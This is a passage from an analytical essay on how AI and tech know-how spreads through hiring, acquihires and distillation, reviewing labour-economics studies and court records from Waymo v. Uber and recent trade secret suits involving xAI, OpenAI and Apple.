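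Some people left Michigan. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that non-competes drove inventors from states that enforced them to states that did not, especially inventors who collaborated widely and did influential work. This migration could have helped California's AI industry attract researchers. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after the reform, and that those who did earned less, probably because their new jobs made less use of their skills.

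The best argument for restricting job moves is that companies will spend more on research and training if competitors cannot hire away the results. The available evidence suggests that this benefit does not outweigh the harm. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) used changes in several states' laws and found that stronger enforcement of noncompete agreements reduced innovation, with the largest effect on the most novel patents and the most innovative companies. The reduction may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because a company that can stop its engineers from joining competitors has less need to patent and can keep more of its inventions secret. The study also covers innovation of every kind, so it does not show whether slower progress in one dangerous technology would be worth the cost.

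### How long acquired workers stay

A company that buys a team keeps the team's know-how only if the team stays. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, used US Census records to compare people who joined companies through startup acquisitions with ordinary recruits. He found that 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of the ordinary recruits.

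Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their employer, while most acquired workers have no say in the sale. Acquired workers who seemed to prefer startups were the most likely to leave. People who left after an acquisition were also more likely to found companies, some of which competed with the buyer, so an acquisition can spread know-how more widely than it would have spread had the startup stayed independent.

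The gap may overstate how many people chose to leave, because Census records do not distinguish resignations from layoffs, and a buyer may not need the startup's sales staff or accountants. This should be less of a problem with acquihires, where the buyer wants the engineers. Christopher Stanton reported a 25% higher yearly departure rate for acquihires, which is much smaller than Kim's gap, although the two figures cover different periods and workers.

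Another reason license-and-hire deals may keep people longer is that workers receive individual offers and can decline them, which gives them some of the choice that Kim thought acquired workers lacked. They also often receive retention stock. Luan left Amazon after less than two years, so these advantages do not keep everyone, but one departure is not evidence about the rest of the Adept team.

The *State of Talent Report* (2025) from the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These figures show which way know-how could have moved, but not how much the new employers learned. They also predate most of Meta's recruiting campaign.

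### Hiring AI workers and company sales

Two recent studies focus on AI workers and use data from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles job histories largely from online professional profiles. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for titles and descriptions containing terms such as "machine learning" or "TensorFlow". They identified about 1.2 million AI workers and traced the moves of those who joined any of 3,502 American listed companies.

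For each company, Wang and colleagues calculated how heavily its recruits' former employers relied on AI workers. If a retailer hired three AI workers from a company where 10% of the staff did AI work and one from a company where 2% did, its score would be the weighted average, 8%. They then tested whether companies with higher scores had higher sales than others in their industry with the same capital, materials, AI staff and other staff.

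Companies with higher scores had only slightly higher sales. The estimated coefficient of 0.005 means that a company with double the score had about 0.35% higher sales, or about $27 million a year for a company with average sales of $7.8 billion. Controlling for the hiring of other information technology workers from technology-intensive companies lowered the coefficient to 0.002, which reduces the difference for that company to about $11 million a year.

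When Wang and colleagues included both AI workers and other IT workers in the same estimate, the coefficient for other IT workers was larger (0.005 against 0.002). They nevertheless describe the AI effect as two to three times larger than that of ordinary IT, because AI workers made up only about 0.2% of employees and IT workers about 2%. That comparison assumes the benefit would grow in proportion to the number of AI workers, which they did not test.

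More surprisingly, the gains seemed to come from hiring out of companies with flat hierarchies or a "lean startup" approach, which means testing rough versions of a product quickly and improving them. Recruits from other companies brought little or no gain. When the researchers included both traits at once, only flatness still mattered. They argue that people in flat companies do a wider range of work and so have more to pass on. As evidence, they found that recruits from such companies listed more roles in their job titles and received larger raises when they moved.

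The study's measure of flatness makes this result hard to accept. The researchers sorted job titles into 12 levels, from owner and chief executive down to ordinary staff, and divided a company's number of employees by the number of levels it used. A company with 60,000 employees and all 12 levels scores 5,000, while a startup with 60 employees and four levels scores 15. The larger company therefore counts as far flatter, so the result may only show that companies benefit from hiring people trained at very large employers. The summary statistics also list 12 as the highest value, although this measure should produce values in the thousands, so the researchers may have used a different measure from the one they describe. Their measure of the lean startup approach counts words in job descriptions such as "validation" and "verification", which appear in many jobs that have little to do with startups.

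A more basic weakness is that the study compares different companies rather than following each one over time. A well-run company might both attract people from AI-heavy employers and sell more, without either causing the other. The researchers tried to address this with two statistical instruments, one based on how strictly recruits' previous states enforced non-competes. But they weighted the states by each company's own hiring, so the instrument depends partly on the choices whose influence it was meant to remove. In about 86% of the yearly observations, the company had hired no AI workers in the previous five years, so the estimate may largely reflect the difference between companies that hire such people and companies that don't.

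### Position in the network of job moves

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, asked whether a company's position in the overall network of job moves matters. They used about 535 million job records to map moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, then ranked the companies with PageRank, a method originally designed to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires people from companies that themselves score highly.

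AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the share of job-changing AI workers who went to the top tenth of companies rose from about 56% to 73%. But the companies at the top changed often. In the United States, about 73% of the most central companies in the network of AI workers kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network of other workers. This turnover somewhat eases the fear that a few companies will control the supply of skilled people.

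Li and colleagues also found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's network score was associated with about 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly, the market value of its shares and debt, minus its cash) the following year. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared each company with itself over time and accounted for how many AI workers it had. The association with profits was weaker and could be due to chance. The association with value was clear for 2010 to 2017 but not for 2018 to 2022, although the difference between the two periods could also be due to chance.

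They then picked 139 companies whose rank had risen unusually sharply and matched each with a similar company whose rank had not. The rising companies were worth about 10% more on average afterward. Their revenue also grew, but there was no clear gain in profit. Both groups had followed similar paths beforehand, which strengthens the evidence. But the rising companies also hired more AI workers, so the gain may have come from the number of recruits rather than where they had worked. Good prospects could also have attracted both engineers and investors. A higher share price is at best indirect evidence that know-how moved.

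The study defines AI work very broadly. Its 213 search terms include "semiconductor", "integrated circuit", "logistic regression" and "virtual reality", so a technician in a chip factory can count as an AI worker. Wang and colleagues used a narrower list. Both teams relied on the same company's records, so their results are less independent than they look.

### Why the leading laboratories may be different

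OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the years these studies cover, so neither study could measure what they gained from hiring. The studies may also miss some of the people whose moves matter most, because many researchers at these companies give their job title simply as "member of technical staff", which contains none of the search terms, and may write little else in their profiles. Both studies end before the recruiting campaigns and large license-and-hire deals of 2024 and 2025.

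A laboratory that wants to keep a training method secret will not patent it, so patent data will miss it. Sales and share prices are also poor measures of AI capability. A laboratory could learn from a recruit how to train a much more dangerous model and show no change in sales for a year.

The average effects could understate or overstate what these laboratories gain from hiring. A few researchers may know methods worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which would hardly affect an average across thousands of retailers, banks and manufacturers. But if the leading laboratories already know most of the same things, a recruit from one has little to teach another. Song and colleagues' finding about distant expertise fits with such an overlap in knowledge, while the prices in recent deals suggest that buyers believe a few researchers do know such valuable methods.

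### How know-how spreads without anyone changing jobs

A laboratory can also learn from published papers, such as the one in which DeepSeek described its reasoning method in January 2025, and sometimes from the mere existence of a product. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained its first reasoning model, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and that the method was worth searching for.

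Another source is the output of a stronger model, which a developer can use to train its own model in a process called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University built a chatbot called Alpaca this way, using 52,000 examples that they generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it.

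Laboratories also discover the same things independently, which has the same effect on a competitor's lead as a leak would.

How far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones is a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread by all these routes together. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model research, calculated the lag from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score similar to what the best publicly available closed models had reached about three months earlier. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two estimates cover different skills and dates, so they do not conflict.

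Either figure could misstate the gap in know-how. Companies test and use their models internally before releasing them, so comparing release dates may understate how far behind an outside developer is. Developers can also train a model to do well on the benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. And some of the lag may come from a shortage of chips, in which case a developer could know a method for months before it had enough chips to use it.

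The lag also cannot show how much any one route contributed. Suppose a laboratory develops a new method, and a competitor could get it in any of these ways:

| Route | Months until the competitor has the method |
|---|---|
| Hiring someone who knows it | 3 |
| Working it out independently | 4 |
| Distilling the laboratory's model | 6 |
| Reading a published account | 10 |

Suppose a competitor gets a laboratory's method after three months, entirely through hiring. If nobody could change jobs, it would still get the method after four months, so a ban on job moves would extend the laboratory's lead by only one month. If the laboratory published the method after two months, hiring would contribute nothing. An outsider can see when the competitor's model catches up, but not how the competitor got the method. In practice the routes also overlap, as when a recruit helps her new colleagues use published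 work.

The countries where models come from provide a weak clue about how much job moves help developers catch up. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier, twice as far as the best Chinese one. Amazon recruits in the same labor market as the leading American laboratories and had already hired much of Adept's team. If job moves largely determined how quickly a developer caught up, Amazon would probably be closer to the frontier than Moonshot, which is in Beijing. But Amazon may have designed Ergo to be cheap to run, and a company does not have to release its best model. Moonshot may also have employed people who had worked or studied with researchers at the American laboratories.

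## The court record in Waymo v. Uber

Outsiders can rarely tell how a competitor caught up. A lawsuit can show more, because each side can demand the other's emails, device records and testimony. The fullest public record of know-how leaving with a team comes from the suit that Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, brought against Uber in February 2017. Most of the disputed secrets were designs for lidar, a sensor that uses lasers to measure distance. These were easier to compare than methods for training models would be, because an expert can take a circuit board apart.

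### The downloads

Anthony Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and became an engineering manager on its self-driving project, then called Chauffeur. Federal judge William Alsup set out the evidence about his departure in a May 2017 order (Alsup (2017), in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*). In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told a colleague that Uber would be interested in buying Waymo's lidar team. On December 3, he searched the company's internal website for how to log in to the server that held its design files. Eight days later, he installed the software the server required and downloaded more than 14,000 files, 9.7 gigabytes in all. He then connected a portable storage device to his laptop for about eight hours, and on December 18 he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system.

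In January 2016 he exported six more documents to a personal device and told the same colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at a new company. Uber executives were already exchanging emails about a list of milestones for that company, which he formed on January 15 as Ottomotto, usually called Otto. He resigned without notice later that month.

A Google forensics engineer found the download around October 2016, ten months after it happened, even though the laptop had been wiped. The engineer found it only because Waymo had become suspicious that summer about how many employees were leaving to join Levandowski. No engineer could have recovered what Levandowski remembered in the same way, and the defense used this at an earlier hearing, arguing that he was "not someone who has to steal anything. He knows this stuff."

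### What Uber learned before the purchase

Uber and Otto expected Google to sue. In March 2016 their law firms hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics company, to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept Google's information or broken their duties to Google. The investigators collected data from 53 devices and online accounts and reported their findings on August 5 in the *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016).

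Levandowski told the investigators that he had found five disks of Google source code, laser files and engineering documents in a closet at home. By his account, he told Uber about the disks at a meeting on March 11. One executive told him to preserve them, while Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Levandowski said that he then took the disks to a shredding company and watched them being destroyed. When the investigators visited the company, nobody recognized his photograph. The closest match in its records was a receipt for five disks, dated March 14 and paid in cash, with an illegible signature.

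Levandowski's personal laptop held about 50,000 Google emails, and Stroz Friedberg's investigators found it "difficult to believe" that he had not known how much he had kept. The laptop's logs also showed that about 24,000 files in a folder named "chauffeur-svn" were moved to the trash on December 14, 2015. According to Alsup, the storage device was attached to his work laptop that same day. The server he had downloaded from was called SVN. The matching date and name strongly suggest that the download reached his own computer. Stroz Friedberg thought that many of his deletions might have been honest attempts to get rid of Google's material, although he also sent a text message in March 2016 about deleting messages every night.

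The investigators also reported that he recruited for his startup while still at Google, discussing it individually with more than 20 colleagues and holding larger meetings at his house. By late March, 16 of Otto's roughly 30 employees had come from Google.

Uber's lawyers asked for interim findings, and on April 11 Uber signed the agreement to buy Otto without waiting for the final report. The same day, an Uber affiliate promised to cover Levandowski's costs from certain legal claims, with a limited guarantee from Uber, according to his bankruptcy lawyers, Keller and Silveira (2022), in *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)*. Uber completed the purchase in August for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work, reporting to Kalanick.

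Uber took on a legal risk along with the team. A new employer's liability depends partly on what it had reason to know, and Uber had paid investigators to find out. Skipping the investigation would not have removed the risk, because Alsup asked whether Uber should have known as well as whether it did. Uber could have protected itself better by refusing to sign until Google had its files back, or by keeping Levandowski away from lidar. Uber told the court that it could find no document showing any limit on his role in its lidar designs. Another recruit from Waymo, Sameer Kshirsagar, had signed offer letters forbidding him to bring or use other companies' confidential information, but Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski.

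### The misdirected email

Google started arbitration against Levandowski on October 28, 2016, but it had no evidence that Uber was using the files until December 13. That day, someone at Gorilla Circuits, which made lidar components for Waymo, mistakenly sent a Waymo employee an email chain with the subject line "OTTO FILES". The attachments were drawings of a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own.

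Waymo then asked the state of Nevada for public records about Otto. On February 9, 2017, it received a document in which Otto told regulators that it had built a custom 64-laser lidar in-house. Two weeks later Waymo sued Uber, Otto and a related company, Otto Trucking, for misappropriation and patent infringement. Uber argued that Waymo should have sued as soon as it found the downloads. Alsup rejected this, noting that Uber also argued that Waymo still had no proof of use. Without the supplier's misaddressed email, Waymo might have known that Levandowski had taken the files but had no grounds for suing his new employer.

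### The May 2017 injunction

Waymo asked Alsup to stop Uber from using its secrets until the trial. Levandowski had refused to answer almost all questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and searches of Uber's servers had found none of the 14,000 files. The best evidence of any use by Uber was therefore its current lidar, called Fuji.

One disputed feature was the position of the laser diodes relative to the edge of their circuit board. A diode can extend past the edge, sit back from it or line up with it, and engineers generally know the advantages of each. Waymo first claimed a broad range of positions as its secret, then, under criticism, narrowed the claim to the specific one it had chosen after long testing. Fuji used the same position. An Uber engineer explained the match by saying that the position "was easy to type", which Alsup did not find credible.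 A second feature, a particular arrangement of boards and diodes, also matched, and Uber could not point to any other lidar that used it. Alsup found "serious questions" about whether both features had come from Waymo, a lower standard than finding that they probably had.

Alsup was much harder on the rest of Waymo's list of 121 alleged secrets. The first item covered any circuit board whose lasers were spaced in a certain way. Beams from lasers evenly spaced behind a lens land further apart on more distant ground, so a long-range sensor has to space its lasers differently. He called this "Optics 101". Such principles belong to "the intellectual equipment of technical employees", and no company can own them. On the same reasoning, an AI laboratory could not claim the idea of changing how quickly a model's weights adjust during training, but it could claim the exact schedule it had found through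 expensive experiments.

The patent claims failed completely at this stage. Waymo's expert had predicted from the misdirected drawings that Uber's lidar would send and receive light through a single lens, but the Fuji lidar did not. An earlier Otto design might have, but Uber dropped it in October 2016, before it became a working prototype.

Alsup's order of May 11 dealt with Levandowski and the files and left the product alone. Uber had to:

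- remove Levandowski from all lidar work and try to stop him from discussing lidar with its staff, suppliers or customers
- use all its authority over him to get the files back to Waymo or the court by May 31
- account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files, after interviewing people as well as searching servers
- list every conversation in which he had mentioned lidar to anyone at Uber or its suppliers
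- let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect its current lidar work, under the eye of a court-appointed monitor.

Alsup let Uber keep developing Fuji, including the two disputed features, because he thought a ban would hurt Uber out of proportion to what Waymo had shown. He also blamed Waymo for overreaching and for changing its definitions whenever Uber answered them. A jury verdict against Uber could still have led to a permanent ban. The order did not restrict the work of the other engineers who had come from Google or stop Uber from employing Levandowski in other roles.

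Keeping Levandowski away from lidar was a sensible remedy for secrets that someone can carry in his head. Alsup wrote that misuse might be "virtually untraceable", since Uber could always attribute a breakthrough to Levandowski's talent. With him off lidar, nobody had to prove where each idea came from. Alsup could justify the restriction because of the downloads, but a California judge would have no such basis for restricting an honest engineer with the same knowledge, as the *Schlage Lock* decision shows.

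Uber had moved Levandowski off lidar shortly before the ruling, so the order had little effect on the company at first. Uber fired him later that month (Bock, *Report Disclosed in Fight Between Uber, Waymo Now Public*).

### The fight over the due diligence report

Uber and Levandowski tried to keep the Stroz Friedberg report secret by claiming attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. A magistrate judge ruled that the privilege did not apply and that Uber had given up work-product protection. In June, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2017) upheld her ruling.

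Levandowski asked the federal appeals court for patent cases to intervene, and on September 13 it refused. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* (2017) summarized the decision as holding that someone who shows work product to one adversary loses the protection against all others. A startup's buyer and seller may expect to be sued together, but they can count as adversaries while they negotiate, so a report they share may end up with the company they fear will sue them.

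On the same day, the court rejected Uber's attempt to use Levandowski's employment contract with Google to move the whole suit into private arbitration, according to another issue of the *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*. If Uber had won that appeal, most of this record would never have become public.

Uber handed over many documents late, on September 21, and the period for gathering evidence had closed by the time the district court's *Order re: Discovery Disputes* dealt with them in October. One was an April email from an Uber lawyer about the case, which Waymo used to ask for more information about the laptops Levandowski had used at Uber.

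### Trial and settlement

Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets in the spring of 2017 and took eight to trial. Otto Trucking had dropped out of the case by then, according to Alsup's *Omnibus Order* (2018). In the order, Alsup complained of a "deluge of accusations" that Uber had thrown away evidence. He had to decide how much of this the jury could hear, since bad conduct during a lawsuit does not prove that a sensor contains someone else's design.

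The trial began on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled on its fifth day. Waymo received 0.34% of Uber's stock, worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation from Uber's latest funding round, as Fortune (2018) reported. The stock was arguably worth less. Axios' *Stunner* (2018) noted that SoftBank had just bought Uber shares from insiders at a price that valued the company at about $48 billion, which would make Waymo's stake worth about $163 million. Waymo had earlier asked for at least $1 billion, an independent monitor and an apology, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2018).

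Uber also agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software, although the suit had concerned only hardware secrets. In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, Khosrowshahi (2018), Uber's new chief executive, expressed regret and accepted that former Waymo employees might have left with Google files. But he said Uber did not believe it had received or used any secrets.

Most commentators thought Uber had done well in the settlement. Robohub's *Uber and Waymo settle lawsuit in a giant victory for Uber* (2018) observed that Uber had paid no cash and had promised only to avoid something it had always denied doing. Axios suggested that the sum might be modest because Waymo had not yet shown economic harm. Waymo had good evidence that its information had been taken, but it also had to prove that Uber used it. It had little evidence of use beyond the matching design features,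 and the case settled before the jury reached a verdict.

Under the settlement, the companies had jointly hired an independent expert to examine Uber's self-driving software. In November 2019, Uber told investors that the expert had made final "adverse findings" about certain functions, which would probably mean paying Waymo a license fee or redesigning them, according to Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*. Waymo told Reuters that this confirmed Uber had misappropriated its software.

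This was the closest the dispute came to a finding that Waymo's know-how had reached Uber, but it does not show that the downloaded files were the source. Otto had hired many of Google's engineers, and some may have rewritten their earlier work from memory. Waymo found out only because the settlement gave an expert access to Uber's code. An AI laboratory that suspects a competitor of using its training methods would not have such access without a lawsuit of its own.

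### Arbitration, conviction and pardon

Levandowski's largest penalty came from Google's arbitration over his contract and his recruiting of colleagues, which had little to do with lidar. The arbitrators ruled for Google in December 2019. They ordered him to repay a $120 million bonus, and interest and legal fees raised the total to about $180 million, according to Bloomberg News (2022). On March 4, 2020, a state court confirmed the award and Levandowski filed for bankruptcy. California lets engineers join competitors, but an employee who organizes a team's departure while still on the payroll can breach duties to the employer.

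Levandowski then sued Uber to make it pay under its 2016 promise. Uber denied owing him anything and accused him of fraud. They settled in February 2022, days before a ten-day trial was due to start. Uber paid Google an undisclosed sum and Levandowski's estate $2 million, and the estate agreed to pay Google up to $30 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Approved to Shop Bankruptcy Plan for Votes* (2022). In January 2025 the bankruptcy judge ruled that Uber's payment to Google counted as taxable income for Levandowski, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Payment in Engineer Bankruptcy Carries Tax Bill, Judge Says* (2025). Such a promise can protect a recruit much less than it appears to.

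The criminal case began when Alsup sent the evidence to federal prosecutors on the day of the injunction. They charged Levandowski in August 2019 with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, and he pleaded guilty to one. In his plea, he admitted taking a weekly status document about the Chauffeur project for his own benefit and Uber's, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* (2020). Stroz Friedberg had found a file with the same name on his laptop in 2016 and noted that he last opened it on February 24, about four weeks after he left Google.

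Levandowski accepted that the theft could have caused a loss of up to $1.5 million, far less than Uber paid for Otto. On August 4, 2020, Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, less than the 27 months prosecutors had asked for, and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution. Alsup let him delay the prison term because of the pandemic, and he had not begun it when President Trump pardoned him on January 20, 2021. The White House (2021) named the investor Peter Thiel among Levandowski's supporters and said that Levandowski had "paid a significant price". The pardon did not cancel his debt to Google.

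### Did the case deter later poaching?

People often describe the case as a warning that made Silicon Valley more careful about hiring from competitors. Alsup meant the prison sentence as a warning, saying that anything short of prison would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets", as quoted in The Ghana Report's *He gets 18 months in prison for stealing Google files*. Waymo called the sentence "a win for trade secret law" in a statement to Gizmodo (2020).

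This claim fits the later hiring record badly, since Meta's recruiting campaign and the license-and-hire deals all came after the case. The companies might have hired even more people without the Waymo case, but nothing suggests this. The rulings also gave companies little reason to hire less, because Alsup punished the copying of files and left Uber free to keep nearly everyone it had recruited.

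Whether the case deterred copying is harder to judge. Later suits accuse other engineers of taking files, so it apparently did not stop everyone. But court records would not include an engineer whom Levandowski's example deterred, and they might also miss one who copied files without being caught. Companies may also have become stricter about what recruits bring with them. Kshirsagar's letters show that Otto and Uber already used terms restricting this in 2016, so finding such terms in a contract today is poor evidence of a change.

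Some of the penalties could deter more than others. Uber's total cost was almost $350 million, according to a Financial Times figure reported in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* (Popa, 2026). That is about half of what it agreed to pay for Otto and much less than Google later paid in the Windsurf deal. A company that values a team in the billions might treat such a sum as an acceptable risk. It would probably worry more about losing the right to use a product, which Uber avoided, or losing years of its executives' time. Kalanick had more to lose personally, since the affair contributed to his removal as chief executive in 2017.

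Levandowski went bankrupt and spent more than five years in litigation, but he never served his sentence and kept working on automated vehicles. In March 2026 Atoms, a company that Kalanick founded after leaving Uber, bought Levandowski's startup Pronto, which automates vehicles for mining and heavy industry. Uber has invested $100 million in Atoms. According to the Financial Times, Levandowski is leading work there on robotaxi technology that could run on Uber's network, but Atoms says it has no plans to enter that market.

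## Trade secret lawsuits involving OpenAI, xAI and Apple

Uber's settlement did not resolve how far a company is responsible for what its recruits bring with them. Two federal judges in Northern California have since faced that question in suits against OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of trying to obtain its secrets about training language models. Apple accused OpenAI of stealing secrets about the design and manufacture of devices. OpenAI denies both accusations and has made a similar one against Apple.

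### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI first sued an individual. In August 2025 it alleged that Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot, Grok, had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI and had admitted it. Li has denied wrongdoing.

Early the next month, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor while xAI tried to recover its files. Li's alleged admission was the kind of evidence that the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires before a judge can put conditions on someone's job.

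Judge Alsup had imposed a similar condition on Anthony Levandowski by barring him from working on lidar, but Uber still had other work for him. OpenAI has little to offer an engineer who may not touch generative AI. Limiting a specialist's duties can therefore amount to banning them from the job, which the Act is supposed to prevent. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it.

### The dismissals of February and June 2026

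In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had poached a group of xAI employees and encouraged them to steal source code and other secrets. Judge Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI around the same time but had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

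When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Lin ruled that xAI's allegations, even if true, would not show that OpenAI had done anything wrong. She did not decide whether OpenAI had any of xAI's secrets.

Ordinary recruiting can lead several people to leave for the same competitor within a short time, because recruits recommend their former colleagues and a company that offers better pay or more computing power offers it to all of them. These departures can look planned, but if they were enough for a lawsuit, any company that recruited successfully could expect one.

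Lin allowed xAI to refile. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its case, did not get them, and filed a new complaint in March that focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI wanted secrets connected with Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. xAI said OpenAI knew that its next ChatGPT update could not compete on complex reasoning. xAI also said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and in other training done after a model has learned from text, and that Li understood both.

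Lin dismissed the new complaint on June 15, this time without leave to amend. She considered it routine for an employer to ask about a candidate's past projects and work out where he would fit best. Treating those questions as encouragement to steal, she wrote, could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

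xAI's argument about motive was weak for a similar reason. Companies generally hire people who know how to do what they themselves do badly, as Meta did in 2025. A motive that fits nearly every hire does little to separate the unlawful ones.

Lin's point about what OpenAI's engineers knew may matter more for AI companies. An interviewer who hears an unfamiliar training method often cannot tell whether it is a secret, a published idea he missed, or the candidate's own new idea. Because AI researchers publish and rediscover so many ideas, interviewers will often have no reason to suspect a breach of duty, and those who do have a reason can easily deny it.

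Within days of suing Li, xAI had kept him from the job he wanted. OpenAI took nine months to end xAI's suit against it but gave up nothing. In both this dispute and Waymo's, the person accused of taking files faced the most serious legal consequences. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to leave without company files on their devices, but companies have less reason to ask what their recruits have kept. A company that neither encouraged the taking of files nor noticed it is hard to sue.

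The dismissal also ended xAI's chance to use the suit to examine OpenAI's records. Waymo was able to examine Uber's records because it already had the drawings sent to it by mistake.

### The io Products acquisition

Apple's dispute with OpenAI grew out of an acquihire. In 2024 Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, founded io Products to build AI devices with Tang Tan, who had led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and other former Apple executives. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy io for about $6.5 billion. According to press reports, io had about 55 employees and OpenAI paid in its own stock. That came to nearly $120 million per employee, more than Google paid per person in the Windsurf or Character.AI deals, although io had no product on sale.

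Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. His division kept hiring from Apple, and by the summer of 2026 more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI.

Buying a startup does not give the buyer rights to trade secrets that the startup's founders learned at a previous employer. An acquihire settles matters with the startup's investors, but the team's former employer may still sue the buyer, as happened to Uber after it bought Otto. Apple named io as a defendant along with OpenAI and argued that the two were in effect one company, so that OpenAI could not avoid a court order by moving the work to another subsidiary.

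The io purchase also led iyO, a maker of wearable devices, to sue, mainly over the companies' similar names. On April 23, 2026, a judge barred OpenAI from using the "io" brand for AI devices while the case continues, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reported. iyO had added trade secret claims against the defendants and Tan in March, according to MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026), but the April ruling rested on the trademark claim.

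### What Apple alleges

Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and an engineer named Chang Liu on July 10, 2026. The following account comes from Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), and no court has yet found any of it to be true.

Liu worked on iPhone electronics for eight years and left for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and ignored its requests to schedule an exit interview. On about February 9, he allegedly found that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. He told Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a colleague who was still at Apple, that this was "so funny". Over the following weeks, Apple says, he downloaded dozens of confidential files while developing hardware for OpenAI. They included a presentation on how Apple makes and tests the main circuit boards in its devices and a compilation of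 technical files more than a thousand pages long.

Apple also alleges that Peng kept Liu informed about current projects, and that Liu told her which confidential material to study before her interview at OpenAI. Liu allegedly told her that another candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about an unreleased product. He also allegedly advised her on how to copy files without attracting the security team's attention and asked her to use LINE, a private messaging app. Peng, whom Apple did not sue, joined OpenAI in April.

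The accusations against Tan mostly concern recruiting. Apple says he used its internal code names in interviews to ask about unannounced products. It also says he told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell", and suggested batteries, circuit boards and shields to one of them. Another candidate was surprised that people could take such things out of the office. OpenAI's instructions to candidates allegedly asked for a technical presentation with slides, design files and prototypes, and an account of how they chose and worked with suppliers.

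Apple also accuses Tan and his colleagues of circulating an internal Apple document on how its managers handle departures, so that recruits would know which security checks to expect. It says they advised recruits to hide where they were going and to sign nothing at the exit interview.

The last group of claims involves suppliers. Apple says that OpenAI or io got an Apple partner to carry out a secret metal-finishing process by misleading it into thinking that Apple had agreed. OpenAI also allegedly used Apple's internal terms to question another supplier about specific power and battery components. If this is true, know-how moved without the suppliers' staff changing jobs, because the recruits only had to know whom to ask and what to ask for.

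Much of this evidence comes from messages that Apple says it found on its own laptops, and Apple admits that it can see almost nothing of what happened inside OpenAI. Its evidence is therefore strongest on how people left and how OpenAI recruited them, and much weaker on whether any OpenAI device contains anything that belongs to Apple.

Some of Apple's claimed secrets are also very broad. They include its ability to coordinate suppliers, sub-suppliers and internal teams, and its knowledge of which approaches its engineers tested and rejected. Alsup narrowed Waymo's case because it claimed general engineering principles as secrets. Apple will probably have to name particular files, designs and processes before a jury hears the case.

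### OpenAI's denials

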